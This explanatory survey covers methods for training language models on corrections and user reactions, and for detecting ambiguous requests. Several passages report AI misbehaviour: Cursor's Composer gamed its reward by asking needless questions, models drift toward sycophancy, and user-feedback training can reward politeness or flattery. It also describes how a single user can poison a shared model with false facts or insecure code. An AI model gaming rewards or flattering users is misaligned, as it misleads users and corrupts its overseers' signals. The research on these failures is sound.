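Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, treat the use of corrections as a skill a model can learn. They first gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models four hard reasoning tests. Larger models generally did better, but every model still left many problems unsolved after several rounds of feedback.

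Their training method, RL²F (reinforcement learning with language feedback), turns ordinary problems with checkable answers into conversations:

1. The student model answers a problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is right, the conversation ends with a reward of 1.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher model explains the mistake without giving the answer. The teacher can see information that the student cannot, such as a reference solution or the results of hidden tests.
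4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its input. If it reaches the turn limit without a right answer, the reward is 0.

The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage is the extra information it has. This makes it unlikely that the student is just learning a stronger model's skills, which was a concern with RLTF. Klissarov and colleagues checked for leaked answers using text matching and a language-model judge, which together flagged 0.3% of cases. However, a hint can still supply much of the solution. In one conversation, the teacher told the student exactly which term to remove from an equation.

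Like two-turn GRPO, RL²F rewards success after feedback. This suits its aim of training an agent to respond well when the user says "keep anything signed", even if the agent's first attempt is no better than before.

The first experiment trained Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics. RL²F improved the model's first answers about as much as fine-tuning on solutions or ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning did. After feedback, the model trained with RL²F did better than the others, and its lead grew with each turn.

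Gemini 2.5 Flash was then trained on a private set of harder mathematics problems and tested on HardMath2, a collection of applied mathematics problems that students wrote for a graduate class. With several turns of feedback, the trained Flash performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model about ten times its size, while single-turn training helped only slightly. Pro had not received the same training, so the result does not show that RL²F removes the advantage of a larger model.

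Klissarov and colleagues attribute the gain to "in-context plasticity", a greater readiness to change an answer in response to new information. In their example conversations, the original Flash often repeats its wrong answer exactly, even after a detailed correction. The trained version works through the hint and changes its approach. In one case, it redoes the calculation to check the teacher's objection before agreeing.

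The teacher responded to each student's own mistakes, so the students received different hints and these examples are not a controlled comparison. One hint to the original model wrongly implied that the main part of a solution could meet the required condition at one end of an interval, although the accepted answer needed a separate correction at each end. The model reasonably replied that the teacher's statements seemed contradictory. Some of its apparent stubbornness may therefore have been a response to poor feedback.

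### What carried over to other tasks

The mathematics training also helped Flash use a teacher's feedback in other subjects. Its score rose from 20.5% to 23.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, from 33.3% to 37.0% on Codeforces programming contests, and from 42% to 56% on Linguini, a set of language puzzles. Single-turn training left all three scores almost unchanged. The average gain was about seven points, mostly from Linguini.

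Klissarov and colleagues also tested RL²F without a teacher on ten interactive tasks, such as games and navigation. It beat both the original model and single-turn training on seven of them, with an average gain of nearly five points over the original across all ten. A word-grouping puzzle, a maze and a circuit puzzle account for more than 80% of that gain, and the average gain on the other seven tasks was only about one point. In a task on eliciting user preferences, RL²F raised the score from 29.3% to 32.5%, while single-turn training lowered it to 27.4%. This small gain hints that practice with a teacher can also help a model get information from a user.

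### Learning to predict the teacher

In a further version, the model also learns to predict the teacher's comments, as in RLTF-FM, and then criticises its own answers at test time. During training it does not see the reference solution the teacher used, so it has to work out the criticism from the attempt itself.

This improved the model's ability to correct itself. It even worked better than having a teacher with the reference solution give the feedback. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from an informed teacher prevents the repetitive loops that biased self-criticism can cause. The result also suggests that knowing the answer does not guarantee good hints, perhaps because the most useful comment depends on what the student can do next.

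RL²F changes the model's weights to make it better at using corrections, but it does not save the corrections themselves, so an agent trained this way would still need a note about signed contracts.

### Social meta-learning and asking for missing information

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) developed a closely related method in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, and the two papers share several authors. "Social meta-learning" refers to how children learn to learn from other people. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 mathematics problems in conversations of up to four turns. Each extra turn reduced the reward for a right answer by 30%, to encourage the model to solve problems early.

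The trained model kept improving for up to ten turns in tests, although it was trained on only four. To check whether this came from extra training attempts, the researchers trained another model on single turns with four times as many attempts per problem. Its first answers were about as good, but it fell behind as the conversation continued. A stronger teacher made little difference during training but helped at test time.

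Each training problem was given in full at the start. Cook and colleagues also tested the model on Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark that splits a problem into pieces and reveals one per turn. The table shows the results for mathematics.

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 93.2% | 67.1% |
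| Social meta-learning with reinforcement learning | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Practice with corrections therefore helped when information was missing, but a gap of 24 points remained between the complete and the divided problems.

The model was slow to learn that asking questions could help, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier training stage called Q-priming. They took conversations in which the student had given a wrong answer and replaced some of those answers with questions, mostly in the early turns. The model wrote these questions with access to the solution so that they would be useful. The researchers then trained it on the edited conversations before starting reinforcement learning. On Lost-in-Conversation, the resulting model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask a clarifying question and made far fewer premature attempts to answer.

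That test provides little evidence of whether the questions were good. The simulated user gives the next piece of the problem on every turn, whatever the model asks, so a vague question works as well as a precise one. With a real user, "do signed contracts count as reports?" would be much more useful than "can you tell me more?"

### When the correction is wrong

A model that readily accepts correction may also give up a right answer when a user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which misleading feedback led models into errors. Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility that their training could encourage sycophancy, but leave the question for future work.

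One concern is that a model trained with RL²F or social meta-learning could learn to change its answer whenever anyone objects, without judging whether the objection is correct. In both methods, a right answer ends the conversation, so the teacher objects only to wrong ones. After an objection, the model can earn a reward only by changing its answer.

Suppose a user objects to 100 answers, and the model has a 50% chance of fixing an answer that really is wrong. The table shows how many final answers would be right under three strategies.

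| Strategy | All 100 objections are right | 70 objections are right, 30 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always change the answer | 50 | 35 |
| Change it only when the objection is right | 50 | 65 |
| Never change it | 0 | 30 |

With only correct objections, the first two strategies earn the same reward, so training has no reason to favour the better one. Adding false objections separates them. If p is the probability that an objection is right and q is the chance of fixing a wrong answer, changing the answer succeeds with probability pq and keeping it succeeds with probability 1 − p. The model should change its answer when

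p > 1 / (1 + q)

With q = 0.5, the model should change its answer only if it thinks the objection is more than two-thirds likely to be right. It has to estimate p from what the user says and its own check of the answer. Training with only false objections would be no better, because the model would learn never to change its answer.

The teacher-student setup could provide this training. The teacher would sometimes argue against a right answer instead of ending the conversation, and the reward would depend on the student's last answer. The false objections would need to be as detailed and confident as the true ones, or the student could learn to tell them apart by style. If too large a share of the objections were false, the student would learn to resist good advice.

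Neither RL²F nor social meta-learning deliberately included false objections, so their results do not show whether doing so would work. Their tests could also miss a student's tendency to abandon right answers, because Klissarov and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, count a problem as solved once the student gets it right. A fuller test would measure how often a model fixes wrong answers after valid corrections and how often it keeps right answers after false ones.

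An agent also has to distinguish factual claims from preferences. If the user says "those contracts expired in 2021", the agent can check the dates and should point out a mistake. If the user says "keep anything signed", the agent has nothing to check, because the user decides what to keep. Mathematics problems involve only claims that are right or wrong, so a model that learns to defend its answers there might also argue with users about what they want.

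## Learning from what users say in ordinary use

The teachers in these experiments were there to comment on the agent's work. Most users only want the work done, but their next message often shows how well the agent did it. After an agent deletes the signed contracts, the user might write "that's not what I meant", rephrase the request, or say thanks and move on. Without paying an annotator, developers get a training example from each exchange, made up of the conversation so far (x), the agent's answer (y) and the user's next message (o).

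The user didn't write o to train a model, so the training method has to infer what o implies about y. A repeated request probably means the agent failed, but "Now do the invoices" after a request for reports could mean that the reports went well or that the user has given up on them.

### ReSpect: learning from signs of approval

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested this idea with people, using a method called ReSpect. A crowd worker and a model saw the same ten tangrams, abstract figures that one person might call a bat and another a lowercase w. The worker knew which three to five of them were targets and described them in a chat. The model could only select or deselect figures, and it won if it selected exactly the targets within 20 turns. Training ran in rounds:

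1. The model played about 330 games with workers.
2. A copy of the model without any training on the game read each action and the messages that followed, and labelled the action positive or negative.
3. The researchers retrained the model on the positive actions from all rounds so far and discarded the others.

The model could label its actions even while it was bad at the game, because it could recognise "try again" as a rejection without knowing which figure the worker had in mind. When people checked the labels, more than 60% were correct. Over 90% of the actions labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction, which matters more than overall accuracy because the model trained only on those actions.

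The share of games won rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. The researchers brought back the original model in the last round to test whether workers had just learned how to talk to the model. It won 33% of its games, so workers' learning can explain little of the improvement. Pairs of human players always won. The study used 7,230 games and cost $11,180, which paid people to play and to check a sample of the results. The researchers did not use these checks for training.

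Versions of ReSpect that also trained on negative labels did worse. A negative label rules out one selection but leaves many others open. ReSpect also reduces a message such as "deselect the last one" to a single label, so it loses the instruction.

### OpenClaw-RL: a vote and a hint

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction as well. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, while people use it. A judge model reads the agent's action and the user's next message.

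It votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority vote becomes a reward. It also decides whether the message contains a usable correction. If so, it writes a short hint, and the agent's model re-scores its original answer with the hint in its input, acting as a self-teacher. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a vote, while "you should have checked the file first" produces a vote and a hint. The training loss adds the two parts with equal weight:

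L = L_vote + L_hint

A poor hint can push the self-teacher far from the original model and make training unstable. The system therefore generates several hints and picks the one that changes the model's most likely next tokens the least. It also limits each token's log ratio. In the earlier SDPO example, "delete" and "keep" had log ratios of −1.39 and +1.39. This system would cut them to −1 and +1 and multiply each by the token's original probability (0.8 and 0.2), which gives advantages of −0.8 and +0.2.

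A language model (Qwen3-32B) played the users in all tests of the personal agent. A student wanted homework answers without formatting that looks machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first answer satisfied the user three times in a row. The comparison methods, Mem0 and Cognee, save lessons in a memory without changing the model's weights.

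| Method | One model shared by all three users | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints worked much better than either alone. But training beat the memory methods only when the users shared a model, and for a single user it was no faster than saving notes. Sharing may have helped because the model learned from three users' conversations at once and their preferences, which concerned different jobs, never conflicted. The preferences were superficial enough to check by counting tokens or looking for phrases such as "well done!".

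Wang and colleagues also trained agents on feedback from programs and screens, without users. Adding votes on each step to the reward for the final outcome raised success from 0.19 to 0.25 in a tool-use task and from 0.31 to 0.33 when operating a graphical interface.

### Training on real conversations

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained on 14,000 conversations, with about 50,000 exchanges, from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They put the user's next message directly into the self-teacher's input, without a judge or a hint.

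The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The selected conversations come from a subset of WildChat (about 3%) that earlier researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
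| Hard mathematics and coding requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, but the data was free and came from conversations with other, older models. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on the hard requests. Fine-tuning it instead to imitate the chatbots' answers in the same data lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' reactions.

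Random conversations did little harm because an irrelevant message barely changes the self-teacher's probabilities. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27\*4?", the advantages for the email's tokens were close to zero.

Companies can do this with live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions as often as every five hours, using billions of tokens each time. In a comparison between versions on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are the company's own figures, published without error margins. Models can also learn from reactions other than words. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor's autocomplete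 model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from which suggestions users accept.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward by asking questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it asked a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. The rate of edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. An agent trained on user reactions can therefore learn to ask questions to avoid penalties, even when it doesn't need the answers, so the training signal has to penalize needless questions.

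### Corrections applied too widely

A user who writes "don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" probably still wants them in messages to friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found that models often apply such corrections where they don't belong. Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a small training set:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of requests the feedback could affect and writes examples of each.
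2. GPT-4 also writes requests that look related but fall outside the feedback. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code only, one such request asks whether Python or Julia is more popular.
3. The researchers add a fixed set of unrelated requests.
4. The model answers everything, then revises its answers to the affected requests in line with the feedback.

Training favours the revised answer over the original where the feedback applies and holds the model to its original answers everywhere else:

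L = L_DPO(affected) + λ₁ L_copy(unrelated) + λ₂ L_copy(related but outside)

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. L_copy is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the model's own earlier answers, and the two λ coefficients set its weight.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model. The middle columns show how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, and how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply. The overall score averages the first number with one minus the second.

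| Method | Where it applies (higher is better) | Elsewhere (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, but first reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on revised answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
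| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt made the model follow it more closely than any other method did. It was also nearly the worst method for applying feedback where it didn't belong, even though the prompt told the model to apply it selectively. Saved notes have the same weakness, although current models are probably better at judging relevance than this one. With C3PO, the model followed the feedback somewhat less closely, but most of the unwanted change disappeared.

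GPT-4 decided where each piece of feedback applied and graded most of the results. It can guess that a rule about Python doesn't cover a question about Julia, but only the user knows whether "keep anything signed" covers one shared folder or every folder they own. An agent may therefore need to ask before it saves the rule.

### Users who are polite, mistaken or flattered

A user's thanks are weak evidence that an agent succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a small agent that shopped in a simulated store with simulated users by day and was fine-tuned each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. When the agent was trained on the true outcomes, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. When it judged its own work instead, its score averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two.

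Kongsilp then used a separate judge that read only the request and the user's reaction. In one case the agent had bought nothing, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this the top score. In three of five runs, the agent trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and from the next day it bought almost nothing.

An improved judge ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their training examples were real successes. The judge accepted only about two examples a day, which may be too few, but Kongsilp does not establish the cause of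 the decline.

Interpreting a user's reply correctly doesn't help when the user doesn't know what happened. In τ²-bench, a customer service test, customers could not see the company's database and often thanked the agent after it had made a wrong change. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on those conversations, agents with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Agents trained on true outcomes also fell, to 13%, so bad examples explain only part of the decline. Kongsilp concludes that a model should learn from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and suggests also using later events such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking.

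Flattery is harder to filter because the user does see the answer and likes it. If an agent praises a weak business plan and the user thanks it, Kongsilp's improved judge would accept the thanks as a clear verdict. OpenClaw-RL's test with a simulated teacher shows how easily this can happen, since it counted warm phrases such as "excellent!" as success whether or not the homework deserved them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) note in their discussion of training on user feedback that OpenAI disclosed sycophancy as a risk in 2025. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving the self-teacher principles for interpreting feedback so that it could discount approval of a false or misleading answer.

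### Users who teach bad behaviour on purpose

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages. That attack was public and involved many people, but Hillel and colleagues show that a single user with no special access can change a model for everyone by submitting prompts and voting on its answers. A few hundred interactions were enough to make 7-billion-parameter models repeat invented facts, spread false financial news or write insecure code.

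To find the upper limit, the researchers placed false examples directly in the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. With 200 of these among 2,000 examples, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. A company that checks each new version on standard benchmarks, as Cursor does, could therefore miss the falsehood.

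Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, so a large number of honest users may not dilute the attack. They call for better auditing of user feedback. Two other plausible defences are capping how much any one account can contribute and keeping what a model learns from a user in that user's own notes or weights, where it can't affect anyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish a hostile signal from a benign one.

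### Whose preferences to learn

Learning from follow-ups assumes that users write them to get something better. *UPSHIFT*, a method that steers an unchanged model separately for each user, makes this assumption explicit. *UPSHIFT* (2026) expresses it as:

E[R_u(new answer) − R_u(old answer)] > 0

Here R_u is user u's satisfaction, and E is the average over messages that contain feedback. The assumption can fail in a single conversation, for example when the model misinterprets the user or the user's goal changes. It also concerns only user u's satisfaction, so another user may prefer the old answer.

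A model with one set of weights for everyone handles conflicts between users' preferences badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a simulated user reverse its preferences after 250 exchanges, for example from short and casual answers to detailed and professional ones, and the model soon adapted. That is right when one person changes their mind, but with two users the model would follow whoever wrote most recently. If 60 of 100 users want short answers and 40 want long ones, a model that can't tell them apart satisfies at most 60.

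Tastes should therefore be stored separately for each user. OpenClaw-RL's results suggest that notes are enough for simple tastes, since training on one user was no faster than using notes. Another option is to train small sets of add-on weights. Stephan and colleagues trained one set for each piece of feedback and combined the sets in pairs with almost no loss in performance, though this doesn't show what happens when two pieces of feedback conflict.

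Shared weights are better suited to storing what doesn't depend on the user, such as how to run a command correctly. A majority of users can still be wrong about a fact, so training should follow the evidence. When colleagues share a folder, one person's instruction to "delete them all" can destroy files that another needs. The agent then has to follow whoever has authority over the files, which it can't determine from the latest message or the most common preference.

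### Feedback from people and from models

Much of the research uses models in place of users, so it matters how feedback from models differs from feedback from users. Stephan and colleagues wrote half of their 100 pieces of feedback themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest, but they did not compare the two halves in length, accuracy or coverage.

Evidence is mixed on whether critiques from people train models better than critiques from other models. Human critiques worked far better than a model's in the ILF study on Python programs, but only about as well as GPT-4o's in Text2Grad. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither directly measured the quality of the critiques.

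In Kongsilp's experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote reactions in the voice of politely unhappy users and later read half of them as approval. The model either wrote the reactions badly or misread them, and either error would matter if models were used in place of real users.

Model critics and users differ more clearly in coverage. A model can critique every attempt, at any length the prompt specifies, whereas users comment when they choose to. Even Kongsilp's simulated shoppers gave few clear verdicts, and the strict judge accepted only 10% to 13% of the agent's successes. But a model critic can report only faults visible in the work or in its instructions, so it misses preferences the user never stated.

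## Measuring uncertainty about what the user wants

An agent cannot detect an unclear request from low confidence alone, because a model can also be unsure how to answer a clear one. For example, a model may get a different result each time it tries a long multiplication, even though the problem has only one right answer. The question "Who is the president of this country?" is unclear, and even a model that knows every president can't answer it until it learns which country the user means.

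Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the second question to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input and remains however much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that these labels don't fit agents well, because an agent can resolve its doubt about the country by asking. Uncertainty about the request is the useful measure for an agent deciding whether to ask.

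### Entropy over sampled answers

One way to measure uncertainty is to sample several answers to the same request, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups. If group i contains a share p_i of the answers, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Suppose an agent plans its response to "delete the old reports" ten times. Seven plans delete the signed contracts along with everything else, and three keep them. Grouping the plans by what they do with the contracts gives an entropy of −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all ten plans agreed and 1 bit if they split evenly. Without the grouping, ten differently worded plans would count as ten different answers and give 3.32 bits. Researchers call the grouped version semantic entropy. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in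 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

A model's ten answers to a multiplication problem could also split seven to three and give an entropy of 0.88 bits, but asking the user would not help. Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5. They mainly report AUROC, the probability that a measure scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 50% is no better than chance. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones on school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 88.2%, but it separated ambiguous factual questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 54.9%.

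Low entropy can also be misleading. If all ten plans delete the contracts, the entropy is 0 even if the user wanted to keep them.

### CLAIM: disagreement between models

Different models may make different assumptions, so *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) collects one answer from each of five models and calculates the entropy over all five. The table compares this method with repeated sampling from one model, showing the share of requests in three test sets that each method flagged as needing a question.

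| Test set | Share that needs a question | Flagged by one model | Flagged by five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 54% | 78% |
| IN3 | 88% | 34% | 73% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 31% | 61% |

The method that used one model flagged too few requests on every test. The method that used five models flagged more, and flagged too many on two tests. The share of requests flagged does not show whether either method flagged the right ones.

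CLAIM flags a request when the entropy of the five models' answers reaches 0.45 nats. The smallest possible disagreement, four against one, gives 0.50 nats, so the rule flags every request on which the models are not unanimous. Models can also disagree because a question is hard, so the rule does not solve the multiplication problem.

Yang and colleagues therefore add a second signal. Another model reads the request and judges whether essential information is missing. If its judgement conflicts with the entropy rule, a further model decides between them. The two signals conflicted on 28% to 47% of the test requests and 52% of the training requests, so they measure quite different things.

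When a request needs a clarifying question, the system writes three candidate questions and simulates a user's answer to each. It then collects new answers from the five models and keeps the question that reduced the entropy most. This takes up to 25 model calls per request, so Yang and colleagues used the system only to label about 10,000 training examples. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on these examples, decides whether to ask in one call. The table shows how often it decided correctly. The last row is calculated from the share of requests that need a question.

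| Training labels | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| Entropy only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Model's judgement only | 73.4% | 76.9% | 51.4% |
| Both, with conflicts settled | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| Both, followed by GRPO | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Asking every time | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |

Combining the signals helped. On CLAMBER, training on entropy alone made the model worse. Even the full method was right on only 65% of CLAMBER's requests. On IN3's 108 requests, always asking a clarifying question would have been right on one more request than CLAIM was.

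### Comparing clarified versions of a request

Hou and colleagues' own method, input clarification ensembling, tries to separate an unclear request from a hard one:

1. A language model writes several clarifications C of the request X, such as "contracts count as reports" and "keep anything signed".
2. The model answers each clarified version several times.
3. The method compares the disagreement between versions with the disagreement within each version.

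The total entropy of the answers Y then splits into two parts:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E_C[H(Y | X, C)]

The last term is the average entropy of the answers to each clarified version of the request. The first term on the right, the mutual information, is the rest of the entropy. It measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received. Hou and colleagues use it to estimate the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous request. The table shows three invented cases in which the answers split 70% to 30% overall.

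| Case | Total | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows each clarification perfectly | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| A hard multiplication, with nothing to clarify | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0.88 bits |
| The agent often fails to recognise signatures | 0.88 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.73 bits |

In the third case, contracts count as reports in half of the versions, and the agent deletes them 90% of the time. In the other half, the instruction is to keep anything signed, but the scans are poor and the agent still deletes the contracts 50% of the time. The request is vague, but the user's answer would help only a little until the agent can recognise a signature.

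This measure also excludes ambiguities that don't affect what the agent does. If one version defines "old" as over 12 months and another as over 13, but no file is between 12 and 13 months old, the agent does the same thing either way and the mutual information is 0.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions, and AmbigInst, a set of instructions they generated with ChatGPT to have more obvious ambiguities. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

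| Measure | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Clarifications written by a model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Clarifications taken from the dataset | 89.8% | 96.7% |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that the main difficulty is thinking of the right clarifications. Some of AmbigQA's ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. Similarly, if the agent doesn't know that the folder contains contracts, none of its clarifications will mention them and the measure will miss the problem. The agent would be more likely to think of the right clarifications if it looked through the folder first.

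The method also takes a lot of computation for an agent that acts many times. Ten answers to each of five versions would mean generating 50 answers before each step.

### Asking the model for a number

Entropy does not show whether the user cares about a difference. If the user asks for a backup before the deletion, the agent might choose a different folder name each time, but most users would accept any of them. Matsnev instead asks the agent directly whether it would be guessing at a preference that the user probably has. At every step, before choosing an action, the agent reports its request uncertainty u on a scale with three reference points:

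- 0 means that the request has exactly one correct interpretation.
- 0.5 means that it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference.
- 1 means that critical details are missing and many interpretations are equally valid.

If u is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. It reports its confidence in the chosen action separately, so a hard but clear step can have low confidence and a u of 0. All this takes one call to the model and works with commercial models whose internal probabilities aren't available.

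Matsnev tested five models on 100 tasks in a simulated online shop and 100 in AlfWorld, the text game about household chores. Half of the requests had details removed, such as a product's colour or where to put an object ("put a mug somewhere"). If an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. In the table, precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests, counting at most one question per task, and recall is the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about.

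| Model | Shop: precision | Shop: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

Matsnev combines precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean. On average, the method scored 0.46 in the shop and 0.68 in the household game. Agents that reported only a general confidence level scored 0.18 and 0.39. But an agent that asked on every task would score 0.67, because half of the requests were incomplete.

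Accuracy, the share of tasks on which the agent correctly decided whether to ask, gives more weight to needless questions. It averaged 68% in the household game, well above the 50% an agent would score by asking every time, but 49% in the shop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked about complete shopping requests more often than about incomplete ones, possibly because "find a shirt under $30" looks like a normal request, while a long list of requirements gives the model more to question. The study does not test this explanation.

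The same number also means different things when it comes from different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1's recall in the household game fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.88. A developer would therefore need to set the threshold separately for each model, using requests known to be complete or incomplete.

Reporting uncertainty may also interfere with the task. DeepSeek completed 54% of the household tasks when it reported only its confidence, and 23% with the full method. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, a small drop for single runs of 100 tasks. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do. Training that removes expressions of doubt, as self-distillation did in mathematics, could make these reports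 less reliable.

A program created the incomplete requests by deleting words from complete ones. Real users more often leave out details they consider obvious, and those omissions may be harder to detect.

### KnowNo: a calibrated cut-off

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, offers a more principled way to set a threshold. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it in a system called KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask a person for help:

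1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and proposes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model treats the options as a multiple-choice question. Its probability for each letter becomes that option's score, f(y).
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − q̂.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

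The value of q̂ comes from calibration. Researchers collect N example scenarios and label the right option in each. For scenario i, they calculate κ_i = 1 − f(right option), which is high when the model gave the right option a low probability. They sort these values from lowest to highest and choose the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the failure rate they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, this is position 341. If the value there is 0.75, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. An agent that gave 0.7 to deleting the contracts and 0.3 to keeping them would then ask. With a cut-off of 0.35, only deletion would remain, and the agent would go ahead without asking.

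The method works because a new scenario from the same source as the examples is equally likely to land anywhere in their ranking. The right option therefore stays in the set with at least the chosen probability:

P(right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

This basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios. An unlucky set of examples could give a cut-off that works badly, so Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter. The guaranteed rate then holds with 99% probability over the choice of examples. If people always pick the right option when the robot offers it, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of its tasks. For plans with several steps, calibration uses the lowest score that any correct step receives, which extends the guarantee to the whole plan.

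#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over all scenarios, so it gives little assurance about any particular request. Suppose 80% of requests are clear and the agent gets 98% of those right. It could fail on two-thirds of the unclear requests and still succeed on 85% of requests overall.

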